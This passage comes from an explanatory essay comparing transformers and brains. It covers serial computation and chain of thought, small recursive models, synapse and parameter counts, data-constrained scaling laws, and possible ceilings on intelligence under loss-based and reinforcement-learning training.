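The theorem also stops applying once a model can use its own output, as in chain of thought, where it writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes is added to its input, and the model then runs through all its layers again. In the cup task, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass has to apply only one swap.

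With enough written steps, a transformer can imitate any computer. Theorists prove this using a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, but it can write down every move and every symbol. To find out what is on the tape at the current position, it does three things:

1. It adds up all the earlier moves to work out where the machine is now.
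2. It finds the last time the machine was in that place.
3. It looks up the symbol that the machine wrote there.

A transformer can also gain steps by looping, which means running the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds serial depth without adding parameters. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work showing that looped transformers can solve tasks like the cup problem with a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. So few loops are enough because each one updates the numbers at all positions in parallel, as in the team's method, while a written step adds only one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can do whatever chain of thought can do in the same number of steps, and strictly more when the number of steps is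 logarithmic.

The table shows what each number of extra steps makes possible for an input of n tokens. The last column ignores constant factors, and several results assume an idealised form of attention that averages only the best-matching positions.

| Extra steps | What a transformer can compute | Passes for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | 1 |
| log n written tokens | Still only problems in TC0 | 10 |
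| log n loops | The five-cup task | 10 |
| n written tokens | The five-cup task and everything an ordinary computer can do in time proportional to n | 1,000 |
| A polynomial number of written tokens, such as n² | With all polynomials allowed, exactly the problems in P | 1,000,000 for n² |
| Unlimited written tokens | Anything a computer can compute | No limit |

These steps take time and memory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which proved the result about P, warns that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. For a problem of n = 1,000 tokens, a model writing 100 tokens a second would take almost three hours to write n² tokens and nearly four months to write n³.

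Each loop processes the whole text, so it takes more computation than writing one token. The network also has to keep its internal values for every position between loops. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* examines looped models that keep only a small, fixed amount of information, and concludes that memory then becomes the main limit. Looping also doesn't replace stored knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which looped and ordinary transformers of the same effective depth did similarly well on reasoning, but the looped ones did much worse on memorisation.

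External tools avoid most of these drawbacks. A model can write a short program that tracks the cups and run it on an ordinary computer, which can process a million swaps in a fraction of a second. The combined system can do whatever the program can, as long as the model writes a program when the task needs one and gets it right.

### Does training find the solution?

When theorists show that a network can express a solution, they show that some setting of its parameters would work, but training may never reach that setting. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the research has concerned what transformers can express, with less attention to what they can learn.

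In some experiments, training results match the theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems, three of which need many steps in sequence. On those three, the transformers succeeded only with chain of thought.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found much larger gaps between the two. Its tasks resemble short computer programs with several variables, and the model has to determine their final values. In the easiest version, each variable keeps its original value. In harder versions, the program repeatedly overwrites variables or adds to them, and in the hardest, it swaps their values like the cups.

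The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on programs with up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it after every token. In theory, one version of Gated DeltaNet can solve the swapping task at any length. The trained network solved it at the lengths used in training but became unreliable beyond about ten times those lengths.

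The transformers didn't fully learn the swapping task even at the lengths they were trained on. They also failed on the easiest version when the programs were long enough, though that version is well within what transformers can compute in theory.

An earlier proof had shown that another version of Gated DeltaNet couldn't distinguish odd totals from even ones, yet the network learned a task that involves this kind of counting and kept succeeding on much longer programs. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, but the rounding in a computer's arithmetic can make such counting possible. Even a valid proof of impossibility may therefore not apply to a real network.

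They also tested openly available models with 7 billion parameters. Without practice on these tasks, the models did no better than chance on swapping at any length. The shortest programs had only eight changes, which the team's method would need three rounds to handle, so the TC0 limit can't explain the failure.

Four commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well when programs only overwrote variables. When programs also added and swapped them, the models' accuracy fell to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, which can write intermediate steps, so the theorem about a single pass doesn't explain their failures either. They may have lost track during a long calculation, or not written enough steps.

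### Small networks that take many steps

If serial depth matters, a small network that takes many steps should be able to beat a much larger one that takes few. Two models from 2025 seemed to show this. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Guan Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and two connected modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly. It refines its answer over up to 16 rounds. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which repeatedly applies a single two-layer network to a draft answer and a set of working notes. In its standard form, this amounts to

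2 layers × 7 updates × 3 cycles × 16 rounds = 672 layers of serial computation

The researchers tested both on difficult Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The table compares their scores with those of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model of the time.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku | Mazes |
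|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

TRM beat DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, but it didn't beat Grok 4, which scored 66.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is also uneven, because DeepSeek-R1 is a general language model, while HRM and TRM learned each type of puzzle separately and can't do anything else.

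ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, investigated where HRM's performance came from in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32 per cent on puzzles that the foundation keeps private. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Refining the answer over several rounds roughly doubled the score, from 19 to 39 per cent, and refinement during training mattered most.

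The foundation also found that HRM depended on training with example grids from the puzzles it was later tested on, though not with the puzzles' answers. Each puzzle had its own learned label, so the model couldn't attempt a new puzzle without further training. When the foundation trained HRM on examples from the test puzzles alone, its score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. Much of its ability was therefore specific to those puzzles.

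These results are good evidence that repeated refinement can make up for a lack of parameters on self-contained puzzles. They give little support to the idea that HRM's brain-inspired hierarchy was responsible, and they don't show that a tiny network could replace a large one on tasks that require broad knowledge.

Researchers have since tried recursion on language. Chen and colleagues describe HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters that cost about $1,500 to train and competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning benchmarks. But they trained it on pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary text, so it is hard to tell how much of its performance comes from looping.

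### Brains take slow steps

A brain has no fixed number of layers. Its circuits contain loops, so signals can keep circulating for as long as a person keeps thinking. The limit on a single pass through a transformer therefore doesn't apply to the brain, but speed does limit it. Wen and Chklovskii roughly estimate that a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel between distant parts of the human cortex, so about 50 such signals could follow one after another in a second. TRM has 672 layers of serial computation, and a chain of that many long-distance signals would take a person about 13 seconds, though neighbouring neurons communicate faster.

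## How do brains and AI models compare in size, data and efficiency?

The usual way to compare a brain with an AI model is to count one synapse as one parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The human neocortex has roughly 150 trillion synapses, so by this measure it is more than 50 times as large. The comparison is reasonable because a synapse and a parameter both set how strongly one unit influences another, and learning adjusts both. It would fail if a synapse stored much more or less than a parameter, or if a neuron did far more with its inputs than an artificial unit does.

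### How much can a synapse store?

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared pairs of synapses in a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. Each pair connected the same axon to the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals and belonged to the same receiving neuron, so learning should have given them the same strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

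In 17 such pairs, the typical variation in size was only about 8 per cent, while sizes across the whole sample ranged 60-fold. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since size closely follows strength, each synapse could store

log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Another method gives lower figures. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* puts the range at 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse across several mammals, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states.

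In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise it. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The figures for synapses and parameters are close, but they measure different things. The synapse figures count distinguishable strengths. By that standard, a 16-bit parameter has 65,536 possible values. The figure of 3.6 bits is the much smaller amount of information that training stored in each parameter, and the synapse measurements don't show how much of their range learning uses. Storage therefore gives no strong reason to reject the one-to-one rule, but the close match could be a coincidence.

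### How many artificial units make one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London investigated how much more a real neuron does than an artificial unit. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from rat cortex. They fed the model random patterns of input pulses, and the networks had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and when the cell would fire.

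A single artificial unit could imitate a very simple model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and leaks charge. The detailed model neuron needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The final version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks (2021)* gives a range of five to eight layers. It traces most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that pass more current when the surrounding stretch of dendrite is already active, which lets neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

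The size of a model that imitates a neuron depends on the model's design, so this result doesn't prove that each neuron is equivalent to a whole deep network. Popular accounts sometimes treat it as proof, which would make the brain far larger than its synapse count suggests. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same simulated neuron with a much smaller model, built from slowly fading memory units and a small network that combines the inputs. The most compact version first sums neighbouring inputs into branches, as a dendrite might.

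The last column below multiplies each imitator's size by the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex.

| Imitating network | Parameters for one neuron | Implied parameters for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' layered network | About 10 million | 160,000 trillion |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 4,300 trillion |
| Leaky-memory model | 53,000 | 850 trillion |
| Leaky-memory model with branches | 8,000 | 130 trillion |

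The smallest network that works is the best guide, since a larger one may have more parameters than it needs. The simulated neuron had 1,278 inputs, so 8,000 parameters come to about six per input. Some of those six presumably describe how dendrites of this type behave in general, which genes would specify, rather than anything the individual neuron has learned. The one-to-one rule could therefore be off by a factor of a few for this neuron, but the experiment doesn't support an error of a factor of a thousand.

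Human neurons may need a larger correction than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested imitated simulated human neurons less accurately than simulated rat neurons.

Transformers also reuse the same parameters at every position in a text, whereas a synapse stays in one place, so a brain that detects the same kind of edge in a hundred parts of the visual field needs separate synapses for each part. A brain could therefore have many more synapses than a network has parameters without being able to do more.

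### Few complex units or many simple ones?

Making each neuron more complex uses material that could have gone into more neurons. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) built networks of the leaky-memory neurons and separately varied the number of neurons, the parameters inside each neuron, and each neuron's connections. It tested the networks on adding two spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia articles.

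Increasing any of the three improved performance. When the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity. The researchers explain this by treating each neuron as a noisy channel. Extra parameters inside a neuron make its signal cleaner, while extra neurons add signals that partly repeat those already there. Leaving out the cost of connections, the information that a layer of N neurons carries is

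information = ½ × sum, for i = 1 to N, of log₂(1 + s ÷ i^β)

Here s is the ratio of signal to noise in each neuron, and β sets how quickly additional neurons become redundant. Suppose that β is 1, that s equals the number of parameters in each neuron, and that there are 16 parameters to divide up:

| Neurons | Parameters in each | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.7 |
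| 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.0 |

With 64 parameters, the best choice becomes eight neurons with eight parameters each, so as the budget grows, the best design has both more neurons and more complex ones. The same happened in the trained networks, where quadrupling a layer's budget changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25.

A limited number of parameters also had to be divided among connections. For a given layer size, each neuron in the best networks had about as many connections as the layer had neurons. Once each neuron had enough connections to the input, most of the benefit came from connections among the neurons.

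This is some of the most direct evidence that the kind of unit matters when the number of parameters is fixed. Complexity and size worked best when they grew together, so the evidence doesn't favour complexity over size. The results come from one family of small networks, although the researchers saw signs of a similar trade-off in transformers. A parameter budget is also a poor stand-in for the energy and space that limit a brain. The human cortex could not follow the rule about connections, since each of its neurons connects to only a tiny fraction of the others.

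### How large are current models?

Developers usually publish the sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7 per cent, are active for each token. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the model's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token.

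If each connection counts as one parameter, the neocortex has about 54 times as many parameters as K3 has in total, and about 1,400 times as many as K3 has active. It isn't clear which comparison is better, because all of K3's parameters can store something but most are idle at any moment. The same is true of the brain, where only some neurons fire at once.

Companies keep the parameter counts of the leading closed models secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer them from how many obscure facts a model knows, such as the year a particular museum opened. A model can't deduce such facts, so it has to store them. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the number of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. By Li's estimates, several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open model in that set. Each estimate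 could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

The method is more informative about what parameters do than about any particular model. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in factual knowledge and active parameters for 41 per cent. Between 2023 and 2026, models of a given size got no better at recalling obscure facts, but over a similar period their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose by about two percentage points a month. Better techniques can evidently improve reasoning without adding parameters, but storing more facts still takes more parameters.

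A person with 150 trillion synapses knows far fewer recorded facts than a large language model. Most synapses may hold something else, such as skills for movement and perception, or the brain may store facts less compactly. A person has also encountered far fewer of those facts.

### How much experience do people and models need?

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research company Q Labs, estimates that a person learns from about 200 million tokens, or about 27,000 words a day for 20 years. Kimi K2 trained on nearly 80,000 times as much text. The gap would remain large even if the estimate were much too low. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words, less than a thousandth of K2's training text.

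Vegesna and colleagues describe the gap in efficiency as a million-fold, but their own figures of 200 million tokens for a person and 30 trillion for a model give a ratio of 150,000. The ratio of parameters to data differs even more. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, a person has about 500,000 parameters per token, ten million times the Chinchilla rule's one parameter per 20 tokens.

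The scaling formula for language models shows how far people are from following it. For a model with 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, the corrected Chinchilla constants predict a loss of

1.82 + 0.006 + 1.91 ≈ 3.74

Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. Such a model would typically give the right next token a probability of about 2 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Chinchilla. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the sizes used to fit the formula, but people plainly learn to use language much better than a model with a loss that high.

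Some of the gap comes from counting only words. People also learn by seeing, hearing, touching and moving, and they choose much of their own experience by asking questions or practising what they find difficult. Evolution shaped the brain before any of this learning began. A language model, however, learns many languages and the contents of thousands of specialist fields, which no person does. A fair measure of efficiency would compare how much data each needs to reach the same ability, which a single ratio of tokens does not do.

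Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that the brain can learn from so little data because it has so many connections. The proposal is to take a network with far more parameters than its data seem to need and train it with large adjustments on a small, varied set of examples. The network would memorise poorly but eventually find solutions that generalise well. Gwern rates the proposal as "unlikely" to be right, but it could be tested by training multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps.

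### What is the best size when data run out?

AI developers now have a practical reason to ask whether extra parameters can make up for missing data, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. When new text runs out, a developer can train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. Repetition helps at first, but a network that is large for its data eventually overfits, meaning it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

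One remedy is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. *Pre-training under infinite compute (2025)* restricted models to 200 million tokens, about the same as the estimate for a person. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength, the measured loss kept falling as models grew, up to 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of parameters to tokens, or about seven parameters per token. This shows that the Chinchilla ratio is the choice that minimises compute when fresh text is plentiful, not a law of learning. The ratio in a person is still about 70,000 times higher than the largest tested.

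Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, added a second remedy. In an ensemble, several networks train separately and a program averages their predictions, so that their individual mistakes partly cancel. The researchers trained networks with 30 million to 398 million parameters on 25 million to 400 million distinct tokens and fitted a formula with five parts:

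loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + overfitting − ensemble gain

N is the size of each network, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of epochs. The overfitting term is zero for a single epoch and grows with the number of epochs and the size of the networks. For M networks, the ensemble gain is proportional to (1 − 1/M)^μ. If μ is 1, as a simple argument about averaging suggests, two networks give half of the maximum gain and ten give 90 per cent.

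Using 100 million training tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations and then got worse with more compute. Baron and colleagues' recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much. Part of the improvement came from adjusting weight decay to the size of the run. Their fitted rule raises weight decay by about a third when the network doubles in size and by more than half when the number of epochs doubles.

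In the Q Labs article, Vegesna and colleagues conclude from this work that the best model size keeps growing with compute when the amount of data is fixed. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, they calculate that the best model would have nearly 2 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the Chinchilla scaling law would give. This is an extreme extrapolation, because it assumes 12,500 times as much text as the largest dataset in the experiments and a billion times as much compute as the largest run.

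The 2 quadrillion parameters are also spread across an ensemble of networks. In Baron and colleagues' analysis for 100 million tokens, the best size for each network rose quickly and then settled near a fixed value, and further compute went into adding networks. *Practical Scaling Laws (2026)* also finds that the best size for a single network levels off when the data are fixed, because the harm from overfitting eventually outweighs the benefit of extra capacity. An ensemble is more like a group of people who work alone and average their answers than like one larger brain. The experiments therefore support much larger networks than Chinchilla's for a given amount of text, but they don't show that a single network should keep growing towards the brain's ratio.

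### Why do people differ so much if size matters so little?

Scaling laws pose a puzzle about human intelligence. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, a network with 10 per cent more parameters would shrink the part of its loss that comes from limited size by

1 − 1.1^−0.34 ≈ 3 per cent

Doubling a language model's parameters would remove only about a fifth of the loss caused by its limited size. If brains followed a similar law, one might expect people to be almost equally able, because human brains rarely differ in volume by as much as a factor of two. Yet some people make original discoveries in mathematics while others struggle with simple arithmetic.

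Perhaps a tiny reduction in loss brings many new abilities, but this explanation works only if small reductions help people much more than the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla suggests. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.06 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Ten per cent more parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss by less than 0.003, which at the same ratio would add about a third of a point.

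The differences between people may also be smaller than they look. Test designers leave out questions that everyone or nobody can answer, because they don't distinguish between people. The remaining questions magnify a narrow range of ability. A test that included recognising faces, following a conversation and walking through a crowded room would make people look much more alike. This must explain some of the puzzle, but the choice of test questions doesn't fully explain the gap between people who can do advanced mathematics and those who can't.

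A third possibility is that people differ mainly in how well their brains work, rather than in brain size. Each person carries many slightly harmful genetic mutations, and some of these could make signals between neurons noisier. Even a little noise would badly disrupt long chains of reasoning. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step argument without error about 61 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent per step this falls to 36 per cent. The same noise would hardly affect a task that takes one or two steps, such as recognising an object.

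Finally, people's brains might differ in architecture, so that some follow a better scaling law than others. This is hard to reconcile with genetics, because IQ follows a smooth bell curve and depends on many genes with small effects, whereas a real change in architecture would probably be rarer and more abrupt. Fine wiring could vary more smoothly, but such differences would be hard to tell apart from differences in how well the brain works.

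Another reply is that the comparison is unfair to brains. The networks behind a scaling law differ only in size, but human brains also differ in their equivalent of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust each parameter at a time. In a brain, these might include how strongly a synapse changes when two neurons fire together. People's brains also differ in axon insulation, energy supply and accidents of development. This variation could largely hide the effect of size among individuals, while averages across whole species would still reveal it.

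A badly tuned large network can perform worse than a well-tuned small one. When Baron and colleagues kept weight decay and learning rate fixed, as earlier researchers had, larger training runs eventually did worse than smaller ones. If human brains varied more in tuning than in size, we would expect some people with smaller brains to outperform others with larger ones.

Noise and tuning are the most convincing explanations, because they also fit the finding that brain volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the differences in IQ. But the puzzle is smaller than it seems, because loss can't be converted into IQ. A 3 per cent reduction in one part of the loss could correspond to a gain of one IQ point or twenty.

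Developers could test the tuning explanation by training a few hundred versions of one model with small random differences in size, settings and data, then giving them all the same tests. If size correlated only weakly with the scores, despite its known effect, the human pattern would need no special explanation.

### Do larger models become more like brains?

If larger networks worked more like brains, findings about one would apply more readily to the other. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested whether they do for vision. They compared more than 600 image-recognition networks with the chain of primate brain areas that identifies objects. For each network, they measured how well its internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in those areas, and how closely its pattern of correct answers and mistakes matched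 that of primates.

As the networks grew and trained on more images, their behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates, but their match with neural activity improved at first and then levelled off. Both patterns held across different architectures and sets of training images. Designs with more built-in structure for vision needed less compute to reach a given match with neural activity, but their match levelled off too.

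A network can thus behave more like a primate without its internal processing becoming more like that of a primate's brain. The study covers object recognition, and a different design or richer training might raise the limit on the neural match. But for the designs tested, increasing size alone did not make networks process images more as the brain does, so similar performance is weak evidence that a model and a brain share a mechanism or will improve at the same rate.

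### What carries over between brains and models?

Brains have limited energy and space, and AI models have a limited number of parameters. In both, these resources are best divided between the number of units and the complexity of each, though the best division will differ. Human brains learn language from far less text than current models use, so language itself does not require that much text. Models must need more because of how they learn and what other input they receive.

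Estimates of the human cortex's equivalent parameter count range from 130 trillion to 160,000 trillion, or about 50 to 57,000 times the size of Kimi K3, depending on which artificial imitation of a neuron they use. The lower end is better supported, but even an exact figure would not be enough to predict when a model will match a person, because capability also depends on data, training and the number of steps a model takes before it answers. Models with a small fraction of the brain's connections already outperform most people on many written tests.

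Scaling exponents are specific to the networks and tasks they come from. The Chinchilla exponents describe how transformers improve at predicting text they mostly see once. Nobody has varied the number of synapses in a brain while holding its design and experience fixed, so there is no human exponent to compare with Chinchilla's.

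## Is there a ceiling on intelligence, and what could set it?

A ceiling is the highest capability that a brain or machine can reach under stated constraints, such as a fixed design, a fixed supply of text or the laws of physics. Diminishing returns mean that each gain takes more resources than the one before. Progress can keep slowing forever without stopping, so diminishing returns are not evidence of a ceiling.

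Two invented test scores show the difference. Both start at 50 and rise with compute, C, which counts multiples of the starting amount:

bounded score = 100 − 50 × C^−0.1

unbounded score = 50 + 5 × log₁₀(C)

Each tenfold increase in compute closes about a fifth of the gap between the bounded score and 100, and always adds 5 points to the unbounded score.

| Compute | Bounded score | Unbounded score |
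|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 74.9 | 65 |
| 1 million | 87.4 | 80 |
| 1 billion | 93.7 | 95 |
| 1 trillion | 96.8 | 110 |
| 10^20 | 99.5 | 150 |

A developer who stopped at a million times the starting compute would probably prefer the method with the bounded score, because it had been ahead throughout.

Whether a score has a ceiling also depends on its units. Suppose an AI system carries out a long task and fails if it gets any step wrong. The number of steps it can complete half the time is roughly

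steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

A system with an error rate of 1 per cent per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.5 per cent the figure is 138 steps, and at 0.1 per cent it is nearly 700. Cutting the error rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent therefore raises accuracy per step only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but makes the length of task the system can handle ten times greater. Accuracy can never pass 100 per cent, while task length has no upper limit.

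### What does irreducible loss limit?

Scaling laws for language models describe how loss falls towards a minimum, called the irreducible loss. This minimum limits how well any model could predict one particular body of text.

If someone in a story tosses a coin and the next word is either "heads" or "tails", even the most intelligent reader can do no better than give each word a probability of one half. The average loss on that word therefore can't fall below 0.69. Names, dates and changes of subject are often unpredictable in the same way.

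Reaching this floor could take far more intelligence than the writers of the text had, so their ability doesn't cap the skill that text prediction can reward. A mathematician with a computer can multiply two 100-digit primes in an instant, then write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factorise a 200-digit number, which is far harder than multiplying. A scientist can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to work out what the result would be.

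Loss also leaves out much of what a model can do with its predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. So a model that learns to work through problems in writing can become much more capable while its pre-training loss stays the same.

### Why can a small fall in loss matter so much?

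Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that only one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and that a better model raises the probability of getting that token right from 1 to 90 per cent. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only

ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

A graph of total loss would barely register the change, though the model has gone from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

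OpenAI's own figures, for its private sample of code, cover a fairly narrow range. The probabilities below are e^−loss.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Model or milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities |

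Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pre-training as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing new mathematics, the space needed for the same code would have fallen by about 23 per cent. The improvement applies to every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the later model gives the correct text about e^23, or ten billion, times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

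Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, lists the abilities models have gained, in order: fluent conversation, expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. But these abilities were matched to loss values only after models had reached them. In thezvi's (2026) blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky comments that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If researchers can't predict which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.70, they can't use loss to predict where capabilities will stop.

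Reinforcement learning also improved over the same period, so lower loss can't explain all of the gain in capability. In Ivanov's comparison of open reasoning models, a formula using only a model's loss and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in its capability score, but models released later scored higher at the same loss. Loss therefore predicts capability well at any one time, but the relation between them changes over time.

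The same data show how easily a pause can look like a ceiling. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An observer in late 2025 could reasonably have fitted a curve that was levelling off, but loss began to fall steeply in 2026.

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This explanation doesn't depend on nearness to a floor. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Ivanov's results weaken one version of this concern, since the loss of open models followed much the same pattern on code, web pages and other text.

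### Could a model learn more than its teachers know?

If a model learned only by imitating people, human ability might limit it in practice, even though greater skill would still help it predict what people write. Reinforcement learning can remove this limit, because the reward need not come from a person. A program can check whether a proof is valid, whether code passes its tests or who has won a game of chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, then beat the strongest chess program of its day.

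Training with automatic rewards is also limited by the difficulty of the available problems. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, or every answer succeeds, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but if it solves the problem 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance is under 2 per cent. Training can therefore continue only while there are problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

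Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far such training goes. Every 100 steps, they tested their models on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that succeeded:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R is the success rate after an amount of training compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
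- A is the fitted maximum, which the success rate approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how sharply the curve rises.

The curve levels off at a real ceiling, A, and the study tested what could shift it, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour.) Many choices that researchers argue about, such as how to normalise rewards or in what order to present the problems, mostly changed how quickly a model approached A and left A itself about the same. Other choices raised A. For example, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers reduced rounding errors and lifted the fitted maximum from 0.52 to 0.61, so this ceiling is not a law of intelligence.

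*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, calls model size the most effective of the four ways of scaling up that the study tried. A large mixture-of-experts model overtook an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters using only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Size and training signal work together, probably because a larger model starts out solving more of the hard problems occasionally, which gives the training something to reward.

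The fitted maximum is also hard to estimate until a run is nearly over. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no maximum, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau typically appears only at compute levels that most researchers can't afford.

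In the invented example below, the S-shaped curve and the straight-line formula are hard to tell apart because they match at the first three points. The S-shaped curve uses R₀ = 20 per cent, A = 60 per cent, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 53% |
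| 160,000 | 58% | 67% |
| 640,000 | 59% | 80% |

At 40,000 GPU-hours, the two formulas differ by about one percentage point, so a researcher who stopped there could easily miss the difference in the noise. But one formula can never exceed 60 per cent, while the other reaches 80 per cent and keeps rising. The second formula must eventually fail, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Measuring further progress would then require harder problems.

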